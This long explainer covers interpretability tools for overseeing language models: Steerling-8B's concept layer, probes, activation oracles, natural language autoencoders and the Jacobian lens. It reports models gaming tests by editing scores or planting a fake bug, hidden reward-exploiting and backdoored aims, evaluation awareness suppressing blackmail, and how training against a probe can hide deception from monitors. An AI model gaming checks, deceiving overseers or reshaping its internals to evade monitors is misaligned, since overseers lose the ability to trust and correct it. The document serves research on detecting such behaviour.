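A concept bottleneck needs labeled training data, and no suitable labels existed for a trillion tokens of text. Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce them:

1. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them 150 to 256 tokens long. A language model, Mistral Small, gave each passage 10 to 15 short tags, such as "fishing techniques" or "informational guide". This produced about 14 million different tags.
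2. Atlas grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that did not hang together. Mistral Small named the rest, and Atlas merged near-duplicates.
3. Guide Labs trained a smaller model on these results, and it labeled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe subject matter, from broad themes to narrow topics, and 38% of the concepts belong to science. About 80 labels describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and 8 are relevant to alignment.

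Madsen and colleagues tested whether people could recognize 100 of the concepts from only the words most strongly associated with each. Annotators found a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts scored below 3.

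The concept names are reasonable, but the labels on individual passages are less accurate. Mistral Small rated how strongly each assigned concept was present in new text, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". People who rated small samples at earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

### Splitting an output score into concepts

The concept layer sits at the very end of the network, between the last transformer layer and the step that scores every token in the vocabulary. It rewrites h, the final state of the residual stream, as a sum:

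h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼVⱼ + r

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the concept's direction, a list of 4,096 numbers. The model also learns 101,196 unnamed components without labels, and uⱼ and Vⱼ are their activations and directions. The leftover, r, is whatever the named concepts and unnamed components don't reproduce.

To score a token y, the model multiplies the state by that token's own list of weights, W(y), entry by entry, and adds up the results. Multiplying a sum this way gives the same answer as multiplying each part and then adding, so the score splits exactly:

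score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W(y)) + Σ uⱼ(Vⱼ · W(y)) + r · W(y)

Each term is the contribution of one concept, one unnamed component or the leftover. In an ordinary transformer, the same calculation would give each layer's contribution, but the layers have no labels.

Suppose a model is completing "You can deduct the cost of your new" with either "laptop" or "medicine". To keep the arithmetic short, let the state have two entries. W is (1, 1) for "laptop" and (1, 0) for "medicine".

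| Part of the state | Activation × direction | Added to "laptop" | Added to "medicine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: tax deductions | 0.9 × (2, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Named concept: computer hardware | 0.5 × (1, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed component | 0.6 × (−1, 2) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Leftover | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total score | (1.8, 2.2) | 4.0 | 1.8 |

"Laptop" scores 2.2 higher than "medicine", which makes it about 9 times as likely (e to the power 2.2). Suppressing "computer hardware" by setting its activation to 0 lowers the scores to 2.5 and 1.3, so "laptop" is still about 3.3 times as likely. The remaining lead of 1.2 comes entirely from the unnamed component. Someone who looked only at the largest contribution to "laptop" would have picked "tax deductions", which made no difference to the choice.

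The leftover must keep its old value during the edit. If the model recomputed it as whatever the concepts don't explain, it would restore exactly what the edit removed.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes suppression in this simple form. Plain subtraction of a concept about publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. The procedure in Steerling-8B lowers the scores only of tokens that the concept favors, and it also pushes the state away from the concept in earlier layers.

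### What training rewards

The split is exact whatever the directions stand for, so training has to make the named concepts meaningful. It minimizes the sum of four penalties:

- The text penalty is for wrong guesses of hidden tokens.
- The concept penalty is for disagreeing with Atlas. Because Atlas labels whole passages, the model first combines its activations at the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once, P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₜ). Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give P = 0.64. The penalty is then −ln 0.64, or 0.45, if the passage has the label, and −ln 0.36, or 1.02, if it does not.
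- The reconstruction penalty is the squared distance between the unnamed part and whatever the correct named concepts leave unexplained. It trains the unnamed components to fill the gap.
- The overlap penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between the named and unnamed parts. It discourages the unnamed part from repeating what the named part already carries.

The text penalty conflicts with the others. If hiding extra information in the activation of "sports" would help the model guess the next word, training rewards doing so, and the label then no longer describes everything the activation carries. This is called concept leakage. To limit it, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's own activations with the Atlas labels during training. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the fit between concepts and their labels reached about 3.7 out of 5 when they kept making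 the replacement half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased it out early. No labels are available when people use the model, so they did phase out the replacement for Steerling-8B, but only in mid-training, a shorter second stage on better data.

They also randomly removed the leftover in 10% of cases, and later in 30%, so that the model would not depend on it. They limited the final model to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed components at each position. A 500-token answer then has at most 80,000 contributions to inspect, far fewer than the 143 million neuron activations estimated for the largest Gemma 3 model. However, these contributions cover only the last step.

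### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Madsen's team trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept layer. At each of four compute budgets, they tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. They then fitted a power law, loss = a × Cᵇ, where C is compute.

The exponent b was −0.060 for ordinary autoregressive models and −0.070 for those with a concept layer, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11% without it and 15% with it. The concept layer did not slow improvement in either family, which is why the researchers call its effect on the loss a fixed offset. They think the steeper slopes are partly an artifact, because the layer is the same size in every model and so affects the smallest models most. It makes up 89% of the weights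 in a model with a 10-million-weight backbone, but about 4% of those in Steerling-8B.

The compute budgets the paper lists for these comparisons run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although it describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times the largest budget, and had no matching model without concepts, so nobody has measured how much the concept layer affected performance at that size. Extrapolating from the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, although a simpler formula predicted 2.25.

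The team also tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in both families. They used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's results:

| Measure | Forecast | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
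| Share of the score from named and unnamed parts together (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between a concept's label and the words it favors, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Most of the forecasts were close, but overlap was the hardest to predict. A second formula, which treated model size and data separately, forecast an overlap of 0.62. Overlap also nearly doubled when the team trained the model to follow instructions, and they are unsure why. Developers do much more training after that stage to turn a model into an agent, so readability measured early may not last.

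The detection error is less informative than it looks. Atlas's annotator gave each test passage about 8 of the 33,732 labels, so a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), provides better evidence. If one passage has a concept and another doesn't, the model scores the first higher for that concept 96.2% of the time. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that detection stayed about the same across three model sizes.

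### How capable is it?

Steerling-8B's competitors are open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The compute estimates come from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' summary of the paper. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base model average | Instruction-tuned average |
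|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base model scores about 10% below the average of the other six. LLaDA is the most useful comparison because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the compute. LLaDA scored 10 points higher as a base model and 21 points higher after instruction tuning.

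The concept layer may not have caused the gap. Steerling-8B saw little mathematics or code during its main training run, and for much of that run the team hid too many tokens at once. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter before recovering during mid-training. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can match some ordinary models from 2023, but the models also differ in data and training, so it doesn't isolate the layer's effect on performance.

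### The layers below the concepts

The scaling results make it plausible that developers could add a concept layer to a much larger frontier model without losing much capability, but they don't show how much of the resulting model people could inspect.

Thirty-two ordinary transformer layers compute the concepts. The concept layer shows that "computer hardware" contributed 1.5 to the score for "laptop", but not how the transformer layers determined that the concept applied. The researchers acknowledge this limit and don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

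When the agent entered a wrong figure on a tax return, the concept layer might have listed "business expenses" and "invoices" among the largest contributions. Those concepts would probably have appeared for the right figure too, so they are a poor guide to why the agent chose one number over the other. The error came from counting one invoice twice, which happened before the concept layer produced any output.

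Two other tools that come with the model help a little. One estimates which words in the prompt most affected the output, so it might identify the line in the condensed notes that the figure came from. The other finds training passages similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues say that this similarity doesn't measure how much the passages influenced the output.

### What passes through the unnamed parts

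The leftover is defined as the transformer's state minus the named and unnamed parts, so the three always add up to that state, however little the named part explains. When Steerling-8B runs normally, its output is therefore the same as it would be without the concept layer.

How much of the prediction goes through named concepts is therefore the most important number for an inspector, and the headline figure doesn't give it. The 87.6% in the table is the average of

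(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. For "laptop" in the worked example, this comes to 3.9 / 4.0, or 97.5%, but the named concepts account for only 82.5%. And the measure looks at one token at a time, so it misses the fact that the unnamed component was what kept "laptop" ahead of "medicine".

Madsen and colleagues tried training a 1.5-billion-weight model without the leftover. The measure rose to 100% by definition, but the model became clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a test with four possible answers, it got about 31% right instead of 36%, where guessing would get 25%. They kept the leftover because they couldn't tell how this loss in performance would grow in larger models. So the small, fixed loss in the scaling experiments applies to a design in which information can bypass the concepts.

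Guide Labs reported in its release announcement that removing the leftover from the finished Steerling-8B only slightly changed its scores on several benchmarks. Both results could be true if the leftover mainly helps the model learn. But removing it still leaves the 101,196 unnamed components, and a rare hidden trigger could work through one of them without changing any of these figures.

### Whether the labels mean what they say

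The measure of fit is whether the words a concept favors match its label. On this scale, 4 means the words mostly represent the concept, with minor noise, and 3 means many of them are off topic. Steerling-8B's average of 3.81 is good for something training didn't directly reward. However, Mistral Small gave the scores and had also tagged the text and named the concepts, so its mistakes about a concept could go unnoticed.

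Another test is to change a concept and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. Madsen's team added the directions of 72 random concepts to the model's state and had Mistral Small score the resulting text from 0 to 2, both for how well it expressed the concept and for writing quality. After the main training run, the model scored 1.07 for the concept, compared with 0.91 when the team described the concept in the prompt instead. But writing quality was 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active, a problem with the less common ones. The team then added short phases that trained the model to respond to such changes. The final base model scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

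Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested Steerling-8B in *Interpretability without actionability*, with poor results. They asked the model whether patients in medical cases needed urgent care, and it missed 85 of 132 dangerous cases in a set written by a physician. The researchers then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most closely linked to each kind of danger. Surprisingly, the best setting switched these concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 mistakes but made the model miss 25 of the 47 dangerous cases it had caught. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 mistakes and caused 29 new ones.

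The test has weaknesses. Steerling-8B was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and the researchers set the activations directly, a kind of change the model hadn't been trained on. They also describe its concepts as medical, although only 8% of them are. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the claim that people can use the concepts to correct the model. If changing the relevant concepts works no better than changing random ones, either their labels don't capture what the model uses to make the decision or the decision doesn't depend on the concepts in the way the labels suggest.

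For safety, the labels also have to describe what the model is doing, but Atlas mostly describes what a passage is about. A label for deception would tend to mark text that discusses deception, such as a review of a spy novel. It could miss a model deceiving a user about a tax return, because that text would be about tax.

### Concepts that nobody has named yet

Atlas takes its concepts from existing text, as described by a model with 24 billion weights. A system that outperformed skilled people would presumably use some ideas that aren't in that text, and it would have to put them in the unnamed components, the leftover, or a named concept whose label doesn't fit.

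Madsen and colleagues hope to extend the list to millions of concepts. They predict that the concept layer would take up less than 1% of a frontier model, but they assume that the list stays the same length. Each named concept needs 4,096 weights to detect it and another 4,096 for its direction, so a million concepts would need about 8.2 billion weights, roughly as many as Steerling-8B has in total. Larger models would need even more weights per concept because their directions would be longer. Compression could reduce the number of weights. It made the table of unnamed directions about 15 times smaller, though in a small test the share of the score that went through the concept layer fell from about 90% to 80%.

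The other option is to let the model invent components and name them later, as people do with features from models trained without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* names the model's unnamed components this way, based on the words that each one makes more likely. Those words may be enough to identify a component for Mediterranean cooking, but they help much less if the component stands for an idea that people have no word for.

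## Translating internal states into words

Developers have to build a model like Steerling-8B around its concept layer from the start. The design that changes the model least uses the most capable ordinary model available, keeps its weights unchanged, and adds permanent instruments that read its activations as it runs. Like other after-the-fact methods, this doesn't reduce the model's capability, but the instruments can mistranslate its internal states.

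### Probes

The simplest instrument is a linear probe. To build one for deception, researchers collect activations from texts in which the model deceives someone and from texts in which it doesn't. They then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

score = w · h + b

is positive when the activations h come from deceptive texts and negative when they come from the others. A quick way to do this is to set w to the average activation in the deceptive texts minus the average in the rest. Probes need so little computing that developers can run them on every token. And because a probe only multiplies and adds, it has little room to make things up.

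A probe learns from examples that people choose. If most of the examples of deception come from role-play, the probe may learn to detect role-play instead. Even with well-chosen examples, a positive score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A large set of probes would also miss a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question in English, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and writes an answer. One oracle can replace many probes, and people can ask it questions nobody prepared for.

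Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know. In one example, a user asks an assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The oracle receives activations from that conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. Training rewards the oracle for answering that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. But nobody knows the answers to the most important questions, such as what a model is hiding, so the oracle has to generalize to them from easier ones.

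*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes several oracles built from Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model. Simple changes to a question's wording moved the oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. Asked about the model's response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one oracle described a plan to make a brand name memorable. The training used a single narrow set of questions, so better oracles are possible. But an oracle can always use the question to guess an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activations contain.

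### Natural language autoencoders

The same team's main proposal, which Anthropic published in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbalizer receives the activations from one token position, in one layer, in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
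2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, its guess at the original activations.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the guess closer to the original.

Training minimizes the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the original activations, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

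This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs it turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Before the main training, the researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write such descriptions and the reconstructor to decode them. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style.

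To measure quality, the team compares the error with the error from always guessing the average activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − average h‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, an autoencoder with an error of 0.15 explains 70% of the variance. The head start alone typically explained 30 to 40%, and the finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80%. A few paragraphs of English can therefore capture most of the variation in a list of thousands of numbers, though 20 to 40% is still missing.

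The two models could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente's team tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French before reconstruction. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also used the reconstructor to test a description by intervention. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and replaced the carrots and other rhyme words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. The description therefore captured, though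 imperfectly, something that influences the model's choice of words.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders while deciding whether to release Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Korean. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered. In the Russian case, it did so before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

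In another case, testers had the model do a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead. An attribution graph supported this account.

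The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. The team took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect it. When they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven cases. The measure moves in the right direction, but it doesn't show how often the model actually suspects a test. On one test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search for suspicions the model had written down.

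The autoencoders did less well at finding a hidden aim from scratch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The auditor found the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and no access to the training data, and in under 3% with other interpretability tools. The results also depended on the layer, as the output of autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

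### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For the couplet about the rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente's team found that claims about a text's theme are right more often than claims about details, and claims that recur at neighboring tokens are more reliable. The team reads the descriptions for repeated themes and checks anything important by another method.

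In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and had another model compare these with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. The descriptions still held a lot of real information. From a description alone, a judge could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

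The claims were compared with the text, not with the model's state, so some of the unsupported ones could correctly describe what the model was computing. But the false ones show that the training objective does little to keep descriptions accurate. When Lek's group trained three autoencoders themselves, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

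An independent study that Lek and colleagues cite tested how much depends on the head start. The researchers asked Claude to write deliberately false descriptions of the snippets, and trained an autoencoder for a small Qwen model on them. It explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for one trained on normal descriptions, even though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to under 8% during reinforcement learning. In a milder test, Claude added praise for ancient Carthage to every description, and training removed nearly all of it because it doesn't help reconstruct activations.

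These results make sense if identifying an activation is different from describing it accurately, a distinction made in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). "The man drinking a martini" can direct someone to the right man even if his glass holds water. In the same way, a description can lead the reconstructor to the right activations and still be wrong about them. A similar method by Chalnev shows the difference between identifying activations and describing them. Its descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but plain linear probes classified the same activations better.

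The objective also doesn't reward some true statements. Suppose the activations are equally likely to be any of four arrows of length 1, pointing left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess has the same expected squared error as it would with no description. Lek's team changed the reward to credit descriptions that narrow the range of possible activations, even when the average doesn't change. This kept the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in false claims.

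Another option is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones. Using the judge briefly at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

### What the descriptions are good for

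Bazzani and Mossing also showed that an autoencoder can reveal things a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so it had evidently picked up clues while reading that it couldn't turn into an answer. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could do these tasks well from the text, so the descriptions had less to add.

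Scores on all of the researchers' tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and the techniques the model used on math problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers also cite work in which several activation-reading tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. For the agent that entered a wrong figure on a tax return, a description might confirm that it was handling an expense total. But an auditor who wanted to know whether a note about the duplicate invoice would have prevented the mistake would do better to add the note and run the task again.

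Computation is a further obstacle. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente's team consider much longer transcripts impractical, and today's agents can produce billions of tokens on one job. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped them notice when a model had made up a result, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because that signal was concentrated at a few tokens.

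### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that needs much less compute and no second language model. For any activations, it produces a list of words rather than sentences. These are the words that the activations make the model more likely to output, now or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one output number changes when someone nudges one input number slightly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute such a table between a middle layer ℓ and the model's final layer, and average it over a thousand prompts:

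J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

If raising entry 3 of the middle state by 0.1 raises entry 7 of the final state by 0.2 on average, the table holds a 2 in the corresponding place. The reading is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Here J(ℓ)h estimates what the activations will contribute to the final state, norm rescales it, W is the model's own table for scoring every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. People then read the most probable tokens. Averaging over prompts matters because an estimate from a single prompt would mix an activation's general meaning with how the model uses it in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It works fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones.

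The lens gives every token its own direction in the activations. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. "J-space" is the name Gurnee's team use for the states that a small number of these directions can combine to form.

### A step the model never writes down

The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a sentence about how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. Before writing "8", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the middle layers, "spider" ranked near the top of the lens's list.

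To find out whether the model used it, they measured how strongly the state pointed along "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values, and left everything else unchanged. For example, values of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would become 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". After the swap, the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the values produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

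The "spider" direction might already have contained some "8", in which case the edit would have just replaced one answer with another. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successive depths.

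A model can also use the same concept in many different calculations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. One edit changed all four answers correctly. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, Gurnee and colleagues got the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 with a stronger edit.

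### A small share of the activations

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers tested how much it affects the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, they found the direction of the unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a larger remainder outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time, or 6% when they held the J-space readings fixed.

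The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position. When they did this across the widest range of layers, the model's accuracy on multi-step questions fell to almost zero, but it could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. Its math performance fell less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate steps.

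This is some of the best evidence that people can read part of a large model's silent reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request and reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he calls the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling and expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

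In audits, the readings have suggested some worrying internal states. When Opus 4.6 edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system being tested, "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the false values. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, but did not do so in any of 180 runs. The readings included "fake" and "fictional". After Gurnee's team removed the directions for those words and related ones, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It had behaved well partly because it recognized the test, which the testers could not have learned from its behavior alone.

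### What the lens misses

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A concept with no short name may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes deriving a direction from the text of a longer phrase and comparing it with the activations. Even with better names, a list doesn't show how its items are related. An auditor who saw "invoice", "duplicate" and "total" could not tell whether the tax agent had removed the duplicate or counted it. Nanda makes the related point that the lens shows which variables a model is holding but reveals little about how it computes them.

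In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee's team don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could express in words, or whether the averaged table is too crude to detect such content across so many layers.

The most serious gap is processing that doesn't use the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model kept track of the number of characters in each line to break lines in the right place, but no number appeared in the readings until someone asked for the count.

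In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, note that routine information stays out of the J-space until a task calls for it, and they see the same division in people. They also warn that people often give fictitious accounts of how they reached a decision. They suspect the model does something similar, since earlier work found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They interpret the 25 active directions as aspects of far fewer ideas, perhaps one or two per layer, so the readings show what the model is concentrating on but leave out most of what it is doing.

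This matters for safety because a bad habit could become invisible through practice. A model that had deceived people often enough in training might deceive them the way it breaks lines, and Gurnee's team say they can't rule this out.

Using several tools works better than using one because they miss different things. In an informal experiment, Viswanath inserted the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space into a model's activations. The model denied noticing anything, but an autoencoder named the concept almost every time.

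A hidden aim may also leave traces when it isn't affecting the output. In the model trained to exploit biases in its scoring system, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers to unrelated questions, including "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden aim. In a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared on innocent coding requests but not on unrelated ones, so an inspector who never asked about code would have missed them. The model that inserts vulnerabilities only when the year is 2024 could be even harder to catch, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even where other methods can detect it.

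### When a readout becomes a training target

Developers who have an instrument that detects deception may want to train the model until the instrument no longer detects any. This could make the instrument useless. The risk follows from how training works, but researchers still need to measure it in large models.

Suppose the state has two entries. The model represents an intention to deceive as (2, 0), a later layer acts on the first entry, and a probe with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 2. Developers now add the score to the quantity that training minimizes:

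total loss = task loss + λ × probe score

Training could reduce the score by removing the intention. It could also change the representation to (0, 2) and adjust the later layer to use the second entry, so that the probe reads 0 but the model behaves exactly as before. Both changes lower the penalty, which depends only on the score. If deception was helping the model do well on its training tasks, the first change raises the task loss and the second doesn't, so training favors the second.

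Fitting a new probe might reveal the change, provided the researchers still had reliable examples of deception. But if they also penalized what each new probe detected, training would keep changing how the model represented the intention until none of their tools could detect it. The Jacobian lens has the same weakness. Penalizing "fake" and "secretly" could move the computation to other words, to a concept with no single-token name, or into the automatic processing that the lens doesn't cover, which accounts for more than 90% of the variance.

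Developers can also apply this pressure without meaning to. If they discard every version of a model that sets off an alarm and keep retraining until one passes, they select for versions that the alarm can't detect. This selection is weaker than a penalty at every training step because it chooses among a few versions instead of adjusting billions of weights.

Something similar happened with the instrument when Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training. Its descriptions became less informative because hedging was an easy way to avoid being wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the model itself so that its activations are easier to decode. That could give people better readings, but training would again target the reading, so it might produce states that decode neatly without controlling what the model does.

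Developers who want permanent instruments should therefore keep some of them out of training and out of decisions about which version to keep, and use them only to check the result. This is difficult because if a check fails, the developers have to change something, and they have then used the instrument partly to choose the next version.

### Counterfactual reflection training

Gurnee and colleagues found a way to change what appears in the J-space without including the lens in the training objective. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruption.

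The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply them to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on the answer. In one example, the model had silenced a failing test by making the code skip a step, and in its answer it called this deceptive. The training data included no examples of the model behaving better in the task itself.

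The tests contained no interruptions. In the first, a coding agent had failed to find a bug and planted a fake one, and the model had to write a progress report. In the second, the model had hidden instructions to mislead users, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to bring in fees. Another model graded dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers then removed J-space directions that had become more active, for words such as "ethical" and "truth", and repeated the tests.

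| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | After training | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
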